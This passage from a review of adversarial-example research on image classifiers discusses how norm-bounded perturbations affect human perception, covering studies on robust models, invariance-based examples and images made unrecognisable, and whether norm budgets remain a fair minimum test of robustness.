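The rule for deciding validity could be wrong in both directions. If an attacked image looks equally like a dog and a horse, and all four labellers guess between the two, at least two will choose the original label 69% of the time. The rule will therefore usually accept the image as valid. The rule could also reject images that were already unclear before the attack. Some probably were, because many CIFAR-10 objects are hard to identify at 32 × 32 pixels. The team members' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals,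 which means they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals.

Three colleagues are too few to represent people in general, although each one's accuracy fell by at least 21%. They also knew they were looking at attacked images, which may have made them doubt what they saw.

AutoAttack altered the images to fool one classifier, and people then viewed the results. It would produce different perturbations against another classifier, so the same 727 images would not necessarily be invalid. An attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues accept that their estimate only measures how often the correct class remained visible, and that other datasets need separate tests.

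### Why robust models lead attacks to change the object

An attack can fool an ordinary classifier by changing fine patterns that people ignore, so the object looks the same to them. A robust classifier has been trained to ignore many of these patterns too. To fool it, an attack has to change features it still uses, and people also use some of these, such as the shape of a head.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by attacking different versions of ResNet-50 with the same L2 budgets. One version had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 or 10. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories.

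At an L2 norm of 30, perturbations made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while those made with the network trained at a budget of 3 led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. The original images and the L2 norm were the same, so the difference must come from the network that guided the attack. A larger training budget didn't always strengthen the effect, since the network trained at 10 produced less disruptive perturbations than the one trained at 3.

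The attacks could also steer people towards a chosen category. People picked the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same perturbation budget, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

On these 224 × 224 images, an L2 norm of 30 is an average change of about 20 grey levels per channel. This norm is 2.5 times the largest allowed by an L∞ budget of 8/255, and almost five times the largest allowed by the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The experiment explains why attacks on robust models can change what people see, but it doesn't show that they do so at the usual ImageNet budgets.

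*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack on a robust classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a network. Fort showed two attacked images, with a perturbation size of 8/255, to a lecture audience along with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience made the same errors as the classifier, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This shows that people can make these errors, but an informal poll on two selected images can't establish how often they do.

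### Small perturbations can influence a choice

A perturbation may influence people without making them mistake the object for something else. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, began with a large L∞ budget of 32 grey levels. They showed 38 people an image very briefly and asked them to choose between its true class and the class the attack targeted, such as dog or cat. For comparison, they added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its norm but removes most of its effect on neural networks.

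People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. In a version of the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, the error rates were 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down one.

Three further experiments used budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered copies of the same image and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The original image might not contain a cat, so people could choose either copy without contradicting what they saw.

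| What people compared | Bias towards the networks' choice, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Perturbation that strengthens the true class, against one that weakens it | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Perturbation towards a wrong class, against its mirror image | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Perturbations towards two different wrong classes | 0.05 to 0.07 |

A bias of 0 means people had no preference, so the effect was a shift of a few choices in every hundred. It grew with the budget and appeared for every class tested.

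The mirror-image comparison is the most useful for judging norms. Both perturbations had the same norm and colours, but one influenced people more because of how its pattern fitted the image. None of the three experiments shows that people would label the image differently if asked what it was.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people agreed with networks on adversarial images only weakly, and that agreement varied widely between people and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for these and other details of the design, agreement fell almost to chance, which is a reason for caution about studies of this kind.

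This objection applies most strongly to Fort's audience, who had only a few classes to choose from. It is weaker for the mirror-image test, where both images contained the same perturbation colours. It also can't easily explain the results of Gaziv and colleagues, because people had the same nine options for every network's perturbations.

### Models that ignore a real change

A classifier can also fail by giving an image the same label after the object in it has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. In one case, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and a classifier trained to ignore small changes still labeled it a 3.

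The researchers altered images of digits in two ways. An automated method slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the one closest to the original, and changed the original to resemble it within the norm limit. A researcher also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them gave the image the same new label.

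| L∞ limit | Automated method | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The L0 version of the automated method succeeded on 55% of the digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 ordinary digits.

At the customary MNIST limit of 0.3, at least a fifth of the digits could be changed so that most people saw a different digit. On the successful examples at this limit, an ordinary classifier agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time, while a classifier adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

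A mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this failure. One classifier was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of test digits under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but many of the images had become a different digit, so the label it guaranteed for them was wrong.

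Tramèr and colleagues argue that changing the budget can't solve this problem. Suppose that thickening the strokes of a 3 changes the image by a norm of 5, while closing its gaps to make an 8 changes it by a norm of 3. A classifier robust only to changes up to norm 2 may fail on the thicker 3. One robust up to norm 5 will classify the thicker 3 correctly but must also label the 8 as a 3.

A better distance measure would rank the thicker 3 as closer to the original than the 8. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always ranks images this way is as hard as classifying them perfectly. If every image of the same class were closer than any image of another class, a program could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest example.

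Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an ordinary classifier did.

### When the object disappears

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) tested changes that destroy an image instead of turning it into another object. The attack reverses the usual conditions by requiring the perturbation to exceed a set L2 norm and the classifier to keep its original label. Five people labelled the resulting CIFAR-10 images, with "cannot tell" as an option.

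| Minimum L2 norm | People's accuracy | "Cannot tell" | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original images) | 85% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 100% |

The classifier's score is 100% because Borji kept only images that it labeled correctly before and after the attack. The last row is based on 12 human answers, so 8% means one correct answer. The fall in human accuracy is too large to dismiss, even with so few participants.

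Most people saw no object in these images, so the images don't show that the classifier missed a new one. Random noise of the same norm made the images about as hard for people to recognise, with 5% accuracy at the largest size. The classifier's error was to remain almost completely confident when people couldn't tell what the image showed.

The attack also succeeded every time against an adversarially trained classifier with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks. Borji concludes that resistance to small perturbations is unrelated to this failure. The reported correlation of about −0.02 is weak evidence for this on its own, because nearly every model failed completely and the failure rates therefore had almost no variation.

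A minimum L2 norm of 16 is about nine times the largest norm that the 8/255 budget allows on these images, so the result doesn't test whether changes within that budget preserve labels. It does show that we can't use a good score within the budget to predict how a model will behave when an image becomes unrecognisable.

### Do norm budgets still work as a minimum test?

The main defence of norm budgets is that a model that fails this simple test will also fail harder ones. This argument works well for ordinary classifiers. No experiment here suggests that the tiny perturbations SuperDeepFool finds for an ordinary ImageNet network change what object people see, and Gaziv and colleagues found that even much larger perturbations generated from an ordinary network had little effect on what people saw.

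The defence also mostly holds for Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier. Of its 2,629 errors under attack, 1,902 were on images that passed the validity test, so most of its failures were real. If errors on the other 727 images can't fairly be counted, the highest reasonable score is about 93%. The classifier scored 73.71%, far below that, so higher scores can still reflect real improvements.

The argument fails when the perturbation limit is large enough to change the correct label of many images. At an L∞ limit of 0.4 on MNIST, people saw a new digit in 88% of the hand-edited images. A model whose labels always matched theirs would keep the original label on at most 12% of those digits under attack. A much higher score means the model is insensitive to changes that people can see, which is a fault.

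Tramèr and colleagues go further and suggest that training for norm robustness may be futile as a way to resist every kind of adversarial example. They found that training with budgets even below 0.1 made MNIST classifiers more likely to ignore real changes. This is a strong objection to using norm robustness as the only training goal, but a weaker one to using norms to find errors, since misclassifying an unchanged object is still an error.

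Norms also make an attack easy to check. Fort examined an attack that other researchers had reported as successful at 8/255 and found that each round started from the previous round's altered image, so the perturbation grew by about 8 grey levels per round and could reach 160. Comparing the final image with the original exposed the mistake without human judges.

A fairer test would set a separate limit for each image, based on the smallest change that makes people give the object a new label. Minimum-norm attacks already look for the smallest change that makes the model switch labels, so the two could be compared. For example, a model is too sensitive if it changes its label at 2 grey levels when people need at least 10, and too insensitive if it keeps its old label until 9 when people see a new object at 7. Sharif and colleagues considered limits of this kind but pointed out that, without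 an automated way to set them, every image might need human judgements.
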